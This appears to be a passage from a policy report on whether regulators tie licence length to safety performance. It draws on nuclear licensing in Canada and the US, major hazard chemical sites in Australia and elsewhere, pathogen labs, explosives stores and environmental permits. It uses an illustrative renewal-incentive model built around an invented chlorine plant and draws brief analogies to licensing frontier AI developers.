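The Commission granted ten years. Perry reported in *Point Lepreau's Licence Renewed, But Only For 10 Years* that it called a standard ten-year licence "appropriate" and cited strong public interest in the hearings and the need to advance reconciliation with Indigenous communities. Neither reason concerned how safely NB Power had run the plant. According to CTV News' *Renewed debate*, the company had admitted at the hearings that its releases of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, were "significantly higher than our peers in Canada", though within legal limits. Under conditional tenure this might have counted against the operator, but Perry did not report it among the Commission's reasons.

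The Commission also ordered its staff and NB Power to present a full update halfway through the licence. The update would take place at a public meeting near the plant, according to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *CNSC renews the power reactor operating licence for the Point Lepreau* (2022). David Coon, leader of the province's Green Party, told CTV News that he saw nothing in the decision that made the update binding under the licence. He would have preferred a renewal after five years. At a mid-term update the operator has to answer questions, but it does not need the Commission's approval to keep running the plant.

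### Darlington in 2025

Ontario Power Generation asked for a 30-year licence for its Darlington nuclear plant. Foglers' *Innovative Regulatory Approaches to Indigenous Rights in Canada's New Nuclear World* (2025) describes the request as the first of its kind. The requested length matched the expected life of the equipment. According to World Nuclear News' *Twenty-year renewal sees Darlington become longest-licensed Canadian plant*, Candu reactors, the type at Darlington, run for about 30 years before they need a major rebuild. The company had nearly finished rebuilding all four of the plant's units.

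Staff supported the full 30 years. Their reasons, given in the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Record of Decision* (2025), suggest that the length of a licence makes little difference to safety. The new licence would contain almost the same conditions as the old one. Staff would keep the same control over the plant, the operator would complete a periodic safety review every ten years, and the Commission could suspend or revoke the licence at any time. Staff had also found that longer licences would not significantly harm their own resources or the knowledge they retain.

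The Commission granted a 20-year licence. It required two comprehensive performance updates during the term and added a condition that the operator continue to engage with Indigenous nations and communities. Foglers, a law firm that had argued for the 20-year term, wrote that the Commission had agreed with its position. The firm quoted a finding that the Commission was upholding the Honour of the Crown, the constitutional principle that the Canadian state must deal honourably with Indigenous peoples.

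Foglers and Ontario Power Generation, which credited the station's performance, both had an interest in the outcome. Both explanations may be partly true. A good record helped the company win support for a long licence, but the licence it received was ten years shorter than the company had requested and staff had recommended.

### Does Canada reward safety with longer terms?

An operator with poor ratings would probably have struggled to get a 20-year licence. The 2002 criteria include a good operating history, and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Licensing nuclear power plants* still lists performance among the factors in staff recommendations. New licence holders normally started with two years and had to build a record before they could expect a longer licence, which is the closest this system comes to making licence length depend on performance.

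A plant's safety record explains little about how long its licence lasts. At the Point Lepreau hearing in 2022, participants proposed terms ranging from three to 25 years for the same plant with the same history. They disagreed mainly about how often the public should be heard and how long the plant would last.

Recent terms have also grown across the industry, as the 2023 staff document and the Darlington decision show.

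| Facility | Previous term | Term requested | Term granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRB Technologies | 7 years | 15 years | 12 years |
| Cameco Fuel Manufacturing | 10 years | 20 years | 20 years |
| Point Lepreau (2022) | 5 years | 25 years | 10 years |
| Darlington (2025) | About 10 years | 30 years | 20 years |

All four holders received longer terms than before, though three received less time than they wanted. The typical term for major nuclear facilities had already risen from two years in the early 2000s to ten. A change in the regulator's general policy is a simpler explanation than every holder becoming safer over those two decades, though that is possible. The regulator's staff attribute the trend to an evolving regulatory framework.

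In none of these decisions did the Commission shorten a licence because of poor performance, which would be much better evidence that terms follow safety. The operator of Point Lepreau failed on fire protection in 2006 and still got the maximum term. Five years earlier, Nuclear Engineering International had reported on Bruce Power, a new company that wanted to take over two large Ontario stations but had never run Candu reactors. Staff recommended licences that would expire in October 2003, less than three years after the hearing. These were short, but no shorter than the two-year licences that almost everyone got at the time.

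The OECD comparison contains a closer example from Switzerland, where reactors had lifetime licences except at two plants. Those plants' licences had end dates because of past technical concerns about the plants, but the comparison does not mention any misconduct by the operators.

A few decisions cannot show that Canada has never shortened a licence for bad performance. The threat of a shorter licence may lead operators who expect a difficult hearing to fix their problems first or ask for less time, and this effect would not be visible in the figures. It is also possible that no such threat exists. Readers cannot tell which is true from the published decisions, because the regulator rarely states what term the same plant would have received with a worse record.

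The other influences on length are easier to see. Public hearings and Indigenous consultation seem to have shortened terms, most clearly at Point Lepreau in 2022. The age of the equipment shaped both operators' requests and the staff's recommendation at Point Lepreau, but a frontier developer would have nothing comparable on which to base a term. Administrative cost favoured longer terms in 2002 but played a small part in the later decisions. The wider economy should have had no influence, since the Commission says it has no economic mandate and will not base its decisions on a plant's economic impact.

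Safety performance in Canada therefore works mostly as a threshold. An operator must perform well enough to get a licence, and probably better than that to get a long one. The evidence does not show that operators who perform better still get more years.

If staff are right that supervision stays the same under any term, a long licence mainly spares the holder the cost and uncertainty of another hearing. The Royal Military College, for example, wanted a longer term so that it could plan further ahead. But an operator that lets its standards slip in the second year of a 20-year licence will not face a shorter term for another 18 years, and most of the managers responsible will have left by then.

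### The American alternative

In the United States, reactor licences initially last 40 years, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can renew them for up to 20 years at a time. The 40-year figure came from economic and antitrust considerations, not from a judgement about how long a reactor can run safely. When a plant performs poorly, the NRC changes how closely it inspects the plant rather than waiting until its licence comes up for renewal.

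Under the Reactor Oversight Process, which the NRC introduced in 2000, a plant's safety performance affects how closely the NRC supervises it but does not change the end date of its licence. Operators report indicators such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, and inspectors grade the seriousness of the problems they find. Each result gets a colour, from green for very low safety significance through white and yellow to red. The NRC uses a published table, the action matrix, to decide how to respond. A plant with only green results gets the standard inspections. Worse results bring extra inspections and meetings with more senior officials, and a plant whose performance becomes unacceptable may have to shut down.

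Under the American system, operators can see in advance what a bad result will lead to, and the consequences follow within months. The Canadian criteria offer neither advantage. But the American system depends on choosing the right indicators, and a plant can score well shortly before a serious failure.

The NRC's safety review for renewing a licence concentrates on whether the operator can manage the ageing of long-lived parts, such as the reactor vessel. It largely leaves current performance to everyday oversight, so an excellent operator does not earn a longer renewal, such as 30 years. US law can also let a plant run past its licence's end date while the NRC considers a renewal application that arrived in time.

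### What periodic reviews achieve without an expiry date

Britain's indefinite licences cover research reactors, fuel reprocessing and atomic weapons sites as well as power stations, according to the OECD comparison, so all of these rely on periodic safety reviews as their main scheduled check. An ordinary inspector mostly checks whether the plant follows its existing rules, whereas in a periodic review the operator compares the whole plant with modern standards, including those newer than its design. The operator also considers how the equipment has aged and any lessons from other plants, then identifies gaps and proposes improvements. It may find much to fix even in a plant that complies with every condition of an old licence.

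Canada now also has such reviews, and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *REGDOC-2.3.3, Periodic Safety Reviews* sets out the requirements. Each review produces a list of improvements called an integrated implementation plan, which operators cannot freely ignore even when they have a long licence. In 2026, Darlington's operator, Ontario Power Generation, had about 19 years left on its licence and wanted more time for two studies in its plan, one on the effects of warm water and the other on fish caught in the plant's water intake. The company's *Our nuclear operating licences* explains that the proposal went to the Commission and that outsiders could apply to take part.

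Scheduled reviews can produce improvements without any threat that the licence will end. They also avoid forcing a regulator to choose between renewing a licence on incomplete evidence and closing a plant that people depend on. But the regulator has to enforce the findings, because no expiry date forces a decision.

A renewal hearing can also let outsiders hold the regulator to account in ways that a technical review may not. In 2022 the group PEACE-NB complained that Point Lepreau's operator had lowered one of the plant's earthquake targets, and asked the Commission to order upgrades. The Commission refused because the target was the company's own goal and had never been a legal requirement, but it had to give its reasons in public. Other participants at the hearing said they could not easily get the documents they needed. The Commission agreed and told its staff to make such documents readily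 available.

A government can combine periodic reviews with licences that expire. In 2002 Spain was moving towards ten-year licences for plants that completed their ten-yearly reviews, and Finland had lengthened its licences from five years to between ten and 20. If reviews and licences follow the same schedule, the regulator has a recent examination of the whole plant when it decides whether to renew.

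## How do regimes for chemical plants, dangerous pathogens and explosives limit licence terms?

The Australian state of Victoria licenses refineries, chemical plants and large gas depots for at most five years and requires a full safety review at each renewal. The regulator can grant a shorter licence to an operator with a poor safety history. This ties licence length to safety performance more closely than Canada's reactor licensing does, where a plant's record explains little about the length of its licence.

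### Longford and the rules of 2000

On 25 September 1998 an explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Victoria, killed two workers and seriously injured eight. The accident affected about 1.4 million households and 89,000 businesses and cost roughly 1.3 billion Australian dollars, according to the Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *Longford, Victoria, September 1998*. A Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, put most of the blame on Esso's management. Oil & Gas Journal's *Commission blames Esso for Longford disaster* (1999) singles out the inadequate training of operators and supervisors.

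The commission recommended that Victoria require safety cases from major hazard facilities, which are sites that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals. Cooke and Sheers (2003), who both worked for the regulator, WorkSafe Victoria, describe the rules that followed in *Safety Case Implementation*. The rules took effect in mid-2000 and covered about 50 sites, from oil refineries to water treatment plants that used chlorine, so Eastmere would have been among them. Operators had until 30 June 2002 to submit a safety case. WorkSafe then had six months to decide whether to grant a licence of up to five years.

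Operators wanted to know in advance how good a safety case had to be, and WorkSafe could not tell them. It believed the standard would become clear only through licensing. It finished its assessment framework about six months before the deadline, too late to influence how operators wrote their safety cases. Many companies with good safety records were surprised by how far they fell short of the rules.

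WorkSafe also realised that some operators might fail because of simple faults they could not fix within six months. After consultation, the government amended the rules to allow WorkSafe 12 months for a site that did not yet comply. Eighteen sites got the extra time, 11 of them in sectors with general performance problems, mostly warehousing and gas. A new office that licensed frontier developers would probably need the same flexibility in its first round, and it would know even less at the start about what a good application looks like.

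### A renewal, step by step

WorkSafe Victoria's *Renewal of a major hazard facility licence* describes the current procedure, which begins long before a licence expires. Suppose Eastmere, the imaginary chlorine plant, holds a Victorian licence that expires on 30 June 2030.

Around the end of 2028, WorkSafe sends the company an oversight history report, which summarises how safely the plant has operated under the current licence. It assesses the plant's risk controls and safety management, and lists incidents and any enforcement action. The forty overdue valve tests and the disconnected alarm would appear in it. *Lessons from Re-licensing Major Hazard Facilities in Victoria, Australia* (Cooke, 2009) describes the renewals of 2007 and 2008, when the report included a traffic-light table. Green meant no significant issues remained, yellow meant significant issues needed improvement, and red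 meant they needed to be resolved or greatly improved. WorkSafe also sent a copy to the company's most senior person in Victoria, which made it harder for a plant manager to conceal bad news.

At about the same time, Eastmere sends WorkSafe a short, voluntary plan for revising its safety case, which lets WorkSafe schedule its work around the company's. During 2029 the company reviews its hazards, controls, management system and emergency plan with its workers. It must consider what has changed since the last safety case, including accidents at similar plants, new research and any houses built nearby. WorkSafe focuses its visits on this review and may assess parts of the safety case early, so that Eastmere can correct mistakes before it applies.

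The application is due by the end of December 2029, six months before the licence expires. It includes the revised safety case, a summary of the changes, and a statement signed by the chief executive or the most senior officer living in Victoria. WorkSafe's assessors check the safety case and send Eastmere their draft findings for comment. In mid-May 2030, about six weeks before expiry, a panel of specialists advises the delegate, the WorkSafe official who makes the decision.

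WorkSafe may not renew a licence unless it is satisfied that the operator can run the facility safely and competently. On its face, this puts the burden of proof on the operator. If the evidence about Eastmere were inconclusive, the delegate would have good grounds to refuse, or at least to grant a short licence.

A renewed licence lasts five years unless the delegate finds reasons to shorten it, and WorkSafe's guidance lists the site's overall performance history as one possible reason. The delegate considers each site individually and, as in Canada, there is no published scale linking performance to licence length. Good performance cannot extend a licence beyond five years, so the best operator in the state gets the same term as an adequate one.

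An operator that fails to get a licence must stop operating or reduce its stocks of dangerous chemicals below a set quantity, according to WorkSafe Victoria's *Major hazard facility*. The second option can be much less drastic than closure. About a tenth of the original 50 sites chose to reduce their stocks and leave the scheme before they were licensed. One, a salvage company, decided that recovering arsenic was not worth the cost of a safety case.

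### Who has received less than five years?

The first round of licensing decisions is the best evidence that safety performance affects the length of a licence. Cooke, Sinclair and Sheers (2004), in *Post Licensing Oversight and Inspection of Major Hazard Facilities*, count 39 decisions by the end of June 2003, 37 to grant a licence and two to refuse one. The vast majority of the licences ran for the full term without conditions. The shortest lasted 18 months, and most of the short ones went to plastics and chemicals companies.

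WorkSafe generally granted a shorter licence when it wanted an operator to revise its safety case early and show that its management system and controls were still adequate. It usually added a condition when it wanted proof that particular controls worked. Cooke and colleagues concluded that both the length of a licence and its conditions indicated concerns about the maturity of a site's safety systems and about its incident history. They worked for the regulator, so they were well placed to know. But they did not name the sites, including the two that were refused licences, or explain individual decisions, so outsiders cannot check whether operators with similar records received similar terms.

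In the second round, WorkSafe renewed every licence on time. As a licence condition, several operators had to show each year that their monitoring was finding and correcting weak controls. Cooke attributes the renewals to early feedback, which gave operators time to fix problems before the decision. In the first round, WorkSafe had refused to comment on drafts, partly because it did not want to seem to approve a safety case in advance. By the second, it was assessing parts of the documents before operators submitted them. Early feedback may well explain why every licence was renewed, but WorkSafe may also have been reluctant to refuse companies it had spent 18 months helping.

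WorkSafe Victoria now publishes the term and conditions of each current licence in its register, *Major hazard facilities*. In early November 2026 the register listed 35 sites, 34 of them with a stated term. Twenty-nine licences ran for five years and five were shorter. WorkSafe does not give its reasons in the register, though some of the conditions suggest them.

The gas company BOC has a three-year licence for its Dandenong site, which expires in August 2028. Its conditions address a problem like the one at Eastmere. BOC had to plan a review of its pressure safety valves and then verify that each valve on a list was the right size. It also had to report on a plan to fix other problems, and its most senior executive in Victoria must meet the delegate to show that the site still operates safely.

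Stolthaven also has a three-year licence for its storage terminal at Coode Island, in Melbourne. WorkSafe required an action plan to deal with the issues its assessors had found. The company must hire an independent expert to check its safety auditing, and its senior executive normally has to meet the delegate every three months. Arch Wood Protection, which has a four-year licence at Trentham, must show that it has enough staff and technical support for safety.

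The other two short licences, for an Elgas gas depot and a Mobil fuel facility at Melbourne Airport, each run for four and a half years. The Elgas licence has no conditions. Both licences may be six months shorter than the maximum for administrative rather than safety reasons.

Poor performance does not always lead to a shorter licence, however. Thirteen of the 29 five-year licences also have conditions, some of them demanding. Supagas received five years for its Dandenong South site even though WorkSafe required it to show progress on water sprays, a fire wall between its gas storage and the tanker loading area, and a site-wide system for detecting leaks and shutting down equipment. The conditions alone do not readily explain why Supagas got five years and BOC three. Four of the five short licences have conditions, a higher share than among the five-year ones. This fits the idea that weaker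 operators get less time, but it is weak evidence because there are so few short licences.

Three entries in the register were past their expiry dates, including one for a Nufarm chemical site that was ten months out of date. WorkSafe may have been slow to update the page, or the sites may still have been waiting for decisions, since the current guidance allows WorkSafe to extend its assessment of a renewal. In 2009 Cooke wrote that the rules did not allow such extensions, and he believed the rigid deadline had strongly encouraged operators and the regulator to work together. If sites can keep operating during a long extension, the expiry date puts less pressure on both.

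### Supervision during the licence

WorkSafe also inspects sites between licence renewals. In late 2003 it began annual inspections, in which a team chose about ten of a site's safety controls and checked whether each was in place and working. A site with a five-year licence could expect about four of these inspections before its renewal, as well as routine visits every one to three months. One aim was to gather evidence for keeping or changing a licence's length and conditions.

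The early inspections also showed that the choice of evidence can change which sites appear safer. The petroleum sector, which included the refineries, reported the most incidents involving hazardous materials in 2003, while utilities such as gas depots and water treatment plants reported relatively few. Yet inspectors found 81 per cent of the sampled controls fully working at the petroleum sites and only 60 per cent at the utilities. A regulator would therefore have favoured the utilities if it set licence terms by incident counts, a lagging indicator, and the petroleum sites if it used the condition of safeguards, a leading indicator. Cooke and colleagues suggest that utilities may have had fewer incidents partly because their sites are simpler.

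Even the incident totals were hard to interpret. Sites reported 168 incidents in 2002 and 143 in 2003, but the number that WorkSafe classed as serious or significant rose from 11 to 16. WorkSafe also suspected that operators had become more aware of their duty to report, which would raise the figures without any change in safety.

Gathering this evidence takes a lot of staff time. WorkSafe planned about 4,000 hours on site for the first round of inspections, which covered 37 sites, and expected preparation and reports to take roughly as long again. That is a little over 200 hours per site each year. A renewal in 2007 or 2008 took about 400 hours, compared with 600 for a first licence. Over a five-year term, WorkSafe would therefore spend about twice as long on annual inspections as on the renewal, not counting routine visits. A legislature that copied only the renewal process would leave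 out most of the work that produces the regulator's evidence.

WorkSafe can also respond to safety problems before a licence expires. After licensing Mobil's Altona refinery in 2007, it saw persistent safety incidents there, more than at other sites of similar size. In June 2010 it added conditions to the licence, as Safety Solutions' *WorkSafe puts licence conditions on refinery* (2010) reported. Mobil had until November to analyse the causes of past incidents, improve its inspection and maintenance, and show that the risk had fallen significantly. The conditions were to last until December 2012.

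In a more recent accident, a fire broke out late on 15 April 2026 at Viva Energy's Geelong refinery, which has a five-year licence until May 2028. Fire Rescue Victoria and the company's firefighters put it out within 13 hours. WorkSafe Victoria's *WorkSafe responds to Geelong oil refinery fire* (2026) reports an initial understanding that no workers were hurt and promises a comprehensive investigation. In early November the register still showed a five-year licence with no conditions, so the fire had not shortened the refinery's licence by then. That may be sensible while investigators are still looking for the cause. On the normal timetable, WorkSafe would send Viva its oversight history report that month, which would presumably cover the fire.

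### Chemical sites elsewhere

New South Wales also limits these licences to five years, according to ABLIS's *Major Hazard Facility Licence and Notification*, a government guide for businesses. Workplace Health and Safety Queensland's *Major Hazard Facilities regulation* gives the same maximum for Queensland and shows that the state charges by the year. In 2023–24, sites in the most expensive tier paid 55,162.40 Australian dollars for each year of their licence, or about 276,000 for five years. A site with a two-year licence would pay the same yearly rate, so the extra cost of a short term comes from having to prepare another application sooner.

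South Africa gives its chief inspector more freedom over the length of a registration but less over its renewal. Under acts.co.za's *Major Hazard Installation Regulations, 2022* (2022), a registration lasts five years unless the chief inspector sets a different period for that site. The inspector could therefore give a careless operator two years and an excellent one ten, whereas Victoria's maximum is five. But the regulation on duration doesn't require the inspector to consider safety performance or any other factor. Under the same regulation, the inspector "shall" renew a registration once the operator has updated its risk assessment and other required documents and paid the fee. Read literally, this wording leaves little room to refuse renewal because of a bad record, although the inspector can suspend or revoke a registration under other parts of the rules.

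Great Britain requires periodic safety reviews for major chemical sites but does not give the sites an expiry date. Under *Review of safety reports*, regulation 10 of the rules on major accident hazards, an operator must review its safety report, which serves much the same purpose as a safety case, within five years of last sending it to the authorities. The operator must review it earlier if there is a major accident, if new facts or technical knowledge justify a review, or if methods for assessing hazards improve. It must also review the report before any modification that could significantly affect the risk of a major accident, and after any change to the safety management system that could have the same effect.

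If Geelong were in Britain, its operator would have to review the safety report immediately after a major accident, even if the next five-yearly review were two years away. It would have to send any revised version to the authorities without delay, or tell them in writing that it had found nothing to revise. The disadvantage is that the operator carries out the review itself, and a poor review does not affect its permission to operate unless the authorities act. They can prohibit a site from operating if its safety measures are seriously deficient, but they have to find the deficiency themselves.

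For frontier AI, a list of events that trigger an early review may be more useful than a shorter term. A new model or a newly discovered ability resembles the modifications and new knowledge on the British list, and neither is likely to coincide with a scheduled five-year review.

### Dangerous pathogens and explosives

In the United States, laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as the anthrax bacterium, must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the health and agriculture departments run jointly. A registration lasts at most three years, after which the laboratory must renew it. Inspectors can visit without notice, and the programme can suspend or revoke a registration if a laboratory breaks the rules.

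The three-year limit is the same for every laboratory, however good its record. The regulations set only a maximum, so officials could grant a shorter term, but the rules contain no scale linking the term to safety performance. Performance matters mainly because laboratories are inspected and can lose their registration. The government does not publish a list of registered laboratories, for security reasons, so outsiders cannot see whether any received a shortened term.

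The United Kingdom's Explosives Regulations 2014 are similar. The police or a local authority can license a smaller explosives store for up to five years, while the Health and Safety Executive licenses factories and the largest stores. The licensing authority must refuse an applicant that is not a fit person to hold explosives, and it can revoke a licence if the holder is no longer fit or the site is no longer suitable. The authority can grant a licence for less than five years, but the rules do not entitle holders with good records to longer licences. As with the laboratories, too little is published about individual decisions to show whether safety performance affects licence length in practice.

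### Western Australia's longer licences

Western Australia instead allowed longer terms for its environmental licences, which limit pollution from industrial sites such as mines and waste plants. The licences had typically lasted one to five years, but the state extended the maximum to 20, according to Mining Monthly's *Longer licence periods to reduce WA red tape*. Albert Jacob, then environment minister, said that "frequently renewing licences does not lead to better environmental outcomes". He expected longer licences to help companies finance projects and to give officials more time to check that they complied.

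His reasons resemble those that Canadian officials gave for longer reactor licences, and he offered no figures to support his claim about outcomes. His argument may also suit pollution better than explosions. A regulator can learn a good deal about a site without a renewal by measuring its chimney emissions every month, but monitoring data provide far less evidence about the risk of rare accidents.

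Sites with the longer licences were still subject to review. According to the Department of Water and Environmental Regulation's *Industry Regulation licence reviews* (2022), officials can start a review at any time. An incident, a complaint, an enforcement case, new science or a change in the law can prompt one. Officials may also schedule periodic reviews for licences of more than ten years. They can examine the whole site or a single type of emission, and they advertise each review publicly for at least 21 days. A review normally ends with new licence conditions, which the department can impose without an application from the holder.

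WorkSafe Victoria must make a decision on each site roughly every five years. In Western Australia, most reviews happen only if an official decides one is needed. A well-staffed department could respond to trouble sooner than a five-year cycle would, but an overstretched one could leave a site on the same conditions for a decade.

### The regimes compared

In the table, an early review includes any action that can change a site's obligations before its licence or registration expires.

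| Regime | Maximum term | What can shorten it | What can trigger an early review | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria, major hazard facilities | 5 years | Performance history or other circumstances of the site | Repeated incidents, which led to new conditions at Altona | WorkSafe's delegate, advised by a panel |
| South Africa, major hazard installations | 5 years, or another period set for the site | The chief inspector's discretion; suspension or revocation | The regulation on duration lists no triggers | Chief inspector |
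| Great Britain, major chemical sites | No expiry; safety report reviewed at least every 5 years | Not applicable | Major accident, new knowledge, or significant changes to the site or its safety management | The operator reviews; the authorities can intervene |
| United States, laboratories with dangerous pathogens and toxins | 3 years | Suspension or revocation; no scale based on performance | Inspection findings | Federal Select Agent Program |
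| United Kingdom, smaller explosives stores | 5 years | The licensing authority's choice of a shorter period; revocation | Doubts about the holder's fitness or the site's suitability | Police or local authority |
| Western Australia, environmental licences | 20 years | No link to performance in the review guideline | Incidents, complaints, enforcement, new science or changes in law | The environmental regulator |

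## Do short or performance-based terms make companies safer?

In theory, a shorter term gives a company a stronger reason to be careful, as long as the regulator can still tell careful companies from careless ones at renewal. If the term is too short for that, it can weaken the reason. The empirical studies cover related policies, mainly higher fines for repeat polluters and rules on how often older drivers renew their licences. None of them isolates the effect of a company's licence length on its accidents.

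### A simple model of renewal

This model is an original illustration with invented numbers. A licensed firm earns a profit of r a year before paying for care. Care, such as testing valves and keeping enough trained staff, costs c a year. The licence lasts T years. When it ends, the regulator renews it with probability q if the firm has taken care and with a lower probability p if it has not. A firm that loses its licence earns nothing afterwards.

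The discount factor d measures how much the firm values next year's money compared with this year's. If d is 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, and a dollar T years away is worth d^T. Let S be today's value of receiving one dollar a year for a single term:

S = 1 + d + d² + … + d^(T−1)

A firm that always takes care earns (r − c)S over its first term. With probability q it then gets a new term and is in the same position as at the start, but T years later. The total value of the licence to this firm, V, is therefore:

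V = (r − c)S + q d^T V, which gives V = (r − c)S / (1 − q d^T)

A firm that never takes care saves c every year but has a smaller chance of renewal. By the same steps, the licence is worth W to it:

W = rS / (1 − p d^T)

Care pays if V is at least as large as W. S appears on both sides and cancels out. Dividing by r leaves:

1 − c/r ≥ (1 − q d^T) / (1 − p d^T)

Rearranging gives the largest share of its profit that the firm would spend on care to protect its licence:

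c/r ≤ d^T (q − p) / (1 − p d^T)

Suppose d is 0.9, q is 0.95 and p is 0.6. The limit is about 0.68 for a one-year term, 0.32 for five years and 0.15 for ten. It falls as terms get longer because any loss of the licence would come later. When d is 0.9, a dollar received in five years is worth 59 cents today, and a dollar received in ten years is worth 35 cents.

If Eastmere, the imaginary chlorine plant, makes a profit of $10 million a year before paying for care, and care costs $3 million a year, then care takes 30 per cent of its profit. On five-year terms, the licence is worth about $65 million to Eastmere if it takes care and $63 million if it does not, so care is slightly more profitable. On ten-year terms, carelessness is more profitable, at $82 million compared with $68 million. On one-year terms, care is far more profitable, at $48 million compared with $22 million.

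These figures assume that inspectors can judge a company as well after one year as after five or ten. If they instead learn so little in one year that a careless firm has a 90 per cent chance of renewal, the limit for a one-year term falls from 0.68 to about 0.24. That is below the 0.32 for a five-year term, and Eastmere would be better off skipping the maintenance. With the other numbers unchanged, one-year terms give a weaker incentive than five-year terms once a careless firm's chance of annual renewal exceeds about 87 per cent.

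The right licence length depends on how quickly the regulator can detect carelessness. A regulator that counts overdue valve tests could use much shorter terms than one that counts only accidents.

A distant renewal would hardly influence an impatient company, and a frontier developer that fears losing a race to a rival may care far more about this year than the next. If it values next year's profit at half of this year's, the limit is 25 per cent of profit on a one-year term but only about 1 per cent on a five-year term.

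The model leaves out other reasons for firms to be careful, such as lawsuits and managers' consciences. It also assumes that the regulator would actually refuse a careless firm a licence.

### What short terms cost

Frequent renewals give regulators more chances to refuse a careful firm by mistake. In the model, such a firm has a 5 per cent chance of refusal each time it applies. Over ten years, its chance of keeping its licence is about 60 per cent with annual renewals and about 90 per cent with renewals every five years.

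That risk discourages investment, including in safety. Suppose Eastmere could spend $8 million on a safer chlorine system that saves $1 million a year in running costs but has no resale value. Those savings are worth $9.3 million today to a careful firm on five-year terms, so the system pays for itself. On one-year terms they are worth only $6.9 million, because the firm may lose its licence before it recovers the cost.

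| Term | Largest share of profit worth spending on care | Careful firm's chance of holding its licence after ten years | Today's value to a careful firm of saving $1 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.68 | 60% | $6.9 million |
| 5 years | 0.32 | 90% | $9.3 million |
| 10 years | 0.15 | 95% | $9.7 million |

A regulator could reduce these costs by making fewer mistakes, for instance by giving a borderline applicant time to correct a problem before refusing it a licence. But the extra time can also help careless firms stay in business.

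Short terms also take more staff time. WorkSafe Victoria spent 400 hours on each renewal, so renewing licences every year in the same depth would have taken it 2,000 hours per site over five years. The company's engineers would also have had to prepare five applications instead of one. A regulator without the extra staff would probably review each renewal less thoroughly, making it easier for careless firms to pass. Western Australia's government gave similar reasons for lengthening its environmental licences.

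Longer terms have a different weakness, because a firm can save its effort for the period just before renewal. If inspectors judged Eastmere only on the fifth year of a five-year licence, it could skip maintenance for the first four. Care in the final year alone would give it the same chance of renewal as care in all five, but would cost about $2 million in today's money instead of $12 million.

Research on tax audits suggests a remedy. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) describes earlier work by Alm and colleagues, who compared two ways of following up a failed audit. When auditors then checked only future years, people could cheat until they were caught and report honestly for the next two periods. When auditors also checked earlier years, people had more reason to comply from the start. A licensing authority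 can do the same by having inspectors collect evidence throughout the term and judging the whole record at renewal. But Cason and Gangadharan point out that regulators often can't check the past, since last year's emissions, for example, can't be measured now if no one recorded them at the time.

### When a longer licence is the reward

Another problem with performance-based terms is that a company has less incentive to take care once it has earned a longer licence. Suppose Eastmere takes care for five years and the regulator rewards it with ten-year licences from then on. Taking care was barely profitable on five-year terms, but on ten-year terms Eastmere would be about $14 million better off if it stopped.

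A longer licence is also a poor reward for firms that intend to stay careful. In the model, extending the term from five to ten years raises the value of the licence by about 4 per cent for a firm that always takes care and by about 30 per cent for one that never does. The careless firm gains more because it avoids a renewal it would have had a 40 per cent chance of failing. A company that plans to behave well just long enough to win a long licence would therefore value the reward most.

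The prospect of a longer licence can still encourage a company to take care before it gets one, especially if its bank would lend more cheaply against it. A regulator could also preserve the incentive during the licence by inspecting the company every year and ending the licence early if it found neglect. If the regulator did this as readily as it would refuse an annual renewal, a ten-year licence would give the same incentive as a one-year licence, and the longer term would mainly save paperwork.

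### Enforcement that depends on past conduct

Economists have studied the same tension in fines and inspections. Companies in the United States often obey environmental rules even though the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursues violators and the expected penalty is small compared with the cost of complying. *Regulatory dealing* calls this an apparent paradox. In 1988 Winston Harrington proposed that companies comply because the agency treats them differently depending on their record.

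Cason and Gangadharan describe a model in which an agency puts each firm in a lenient or a strict group. The agency inspects the strict group more often and fines its violators more heavily. A firm caught violating in the lenient group moves to the strict one, and a firm found complying in the strict group has some chance of returning.

In their laboratory experiment, compliance costs a firm 200 per period. In the strict group, the chance of inspection is 50 per cent and the fine is 300, so violating costs 150 on average. A firm that looked only at the current period would therefore violate. But firms that look ahead have a reason to comply, because passing an inspection gives them a 90 per cent chance of returning to the lenient group, where the chance of inspection is 20 per cent, the fine is 50, and violating costs only 10 on average.

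With the same discount factor of 0.9 as in the Eastmere example, their formulas give a total expected cost of about 877 for a firm that complies while in the strict group and violates while in the lenient one. Violating all the time would cost 1,500, so the prospect of lenient treatment makes compliance worthwhile even though the fine alone does not. If the chance of release after a successful inspection falls to 10 per cent, the first strategy costs about 1,737 and the firm does better to violate all the time. By the same reasoning, a company on a two-year licence needs a realistic prospect of earning a longer one.

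In the model, firms with low compliance costs always comply, firms with very high costs never do, and firms in between comply when they are in the strict group but cheat when they are in the lenient one. This would be a serious flaw in a licensing system, because the companies with the longest licences and the best reputations could be the ones breaking the rules.

Cason and Gangadharan tested the predictions on 114 Purdue University undergraduates, who each made 61 choices about whether to comply. With the costs and the high chance of release described above, a player who always chose the more profitable option would never comply in the lenient group and always comply in the strict one. The students complied 11 per cent of the time in the lenient group and 63 per cent in the strict group. This difference was in the predicted direction but much smaller than predicted, which the researchers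 attribute to people choosing the more profitable option often rather than always. Students playing for about $13 each are a weak guide to how a large company behaves, although a company with specialist lawyers might well calculate more exactly than they did.

Studies of real firms provide some support. Cason and Gangadharan report that Helland (1998) found regulators inspected American pulp and paper mills more often for three to six months after a violation. Eckert (2004) found that inspections of Canadian petroleum storage sites deterred later violations, though only slightly. But these effects are hard to measure because researchers rarely know what firms do when nobody inspects them.

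Harsher versions of the scheme depend more on accurate inspections. In a model by Greenberg (1984), habitual offenders enter a third group that they can never leave, and this threat can greatly reduce violations. But if inspectors sometimes mistake a compliant firm for a violator, every firm eventually ends up in the third group. A rule that a company may never regain a lost licence would have the same problem.

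Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, challenges Harrington's assumptions that all firms are alike and that the regulator knows what compliance costs them. Without those assumptions, the scheme does not necessarily produce as much compliance. *Regulatory dealing* offers a different explanation of the paradox. The agency may overlook some violations to get better compliance elsewhere, so a lenient enforcement record could result from bargaining. If licensing worked that way, outsiders could not safely treat a long licence as evidence of good conduct on every point.

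### Responsive regulation

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's theory of responsive regulation relies less on firms making exact calculations. Some managers obey the law because it is the law, some because it is profitable, and many for both reasons at different times. A regulator can turn willing firms against it by punishing everyone, but it encourages others to take advantage if it only persuades.

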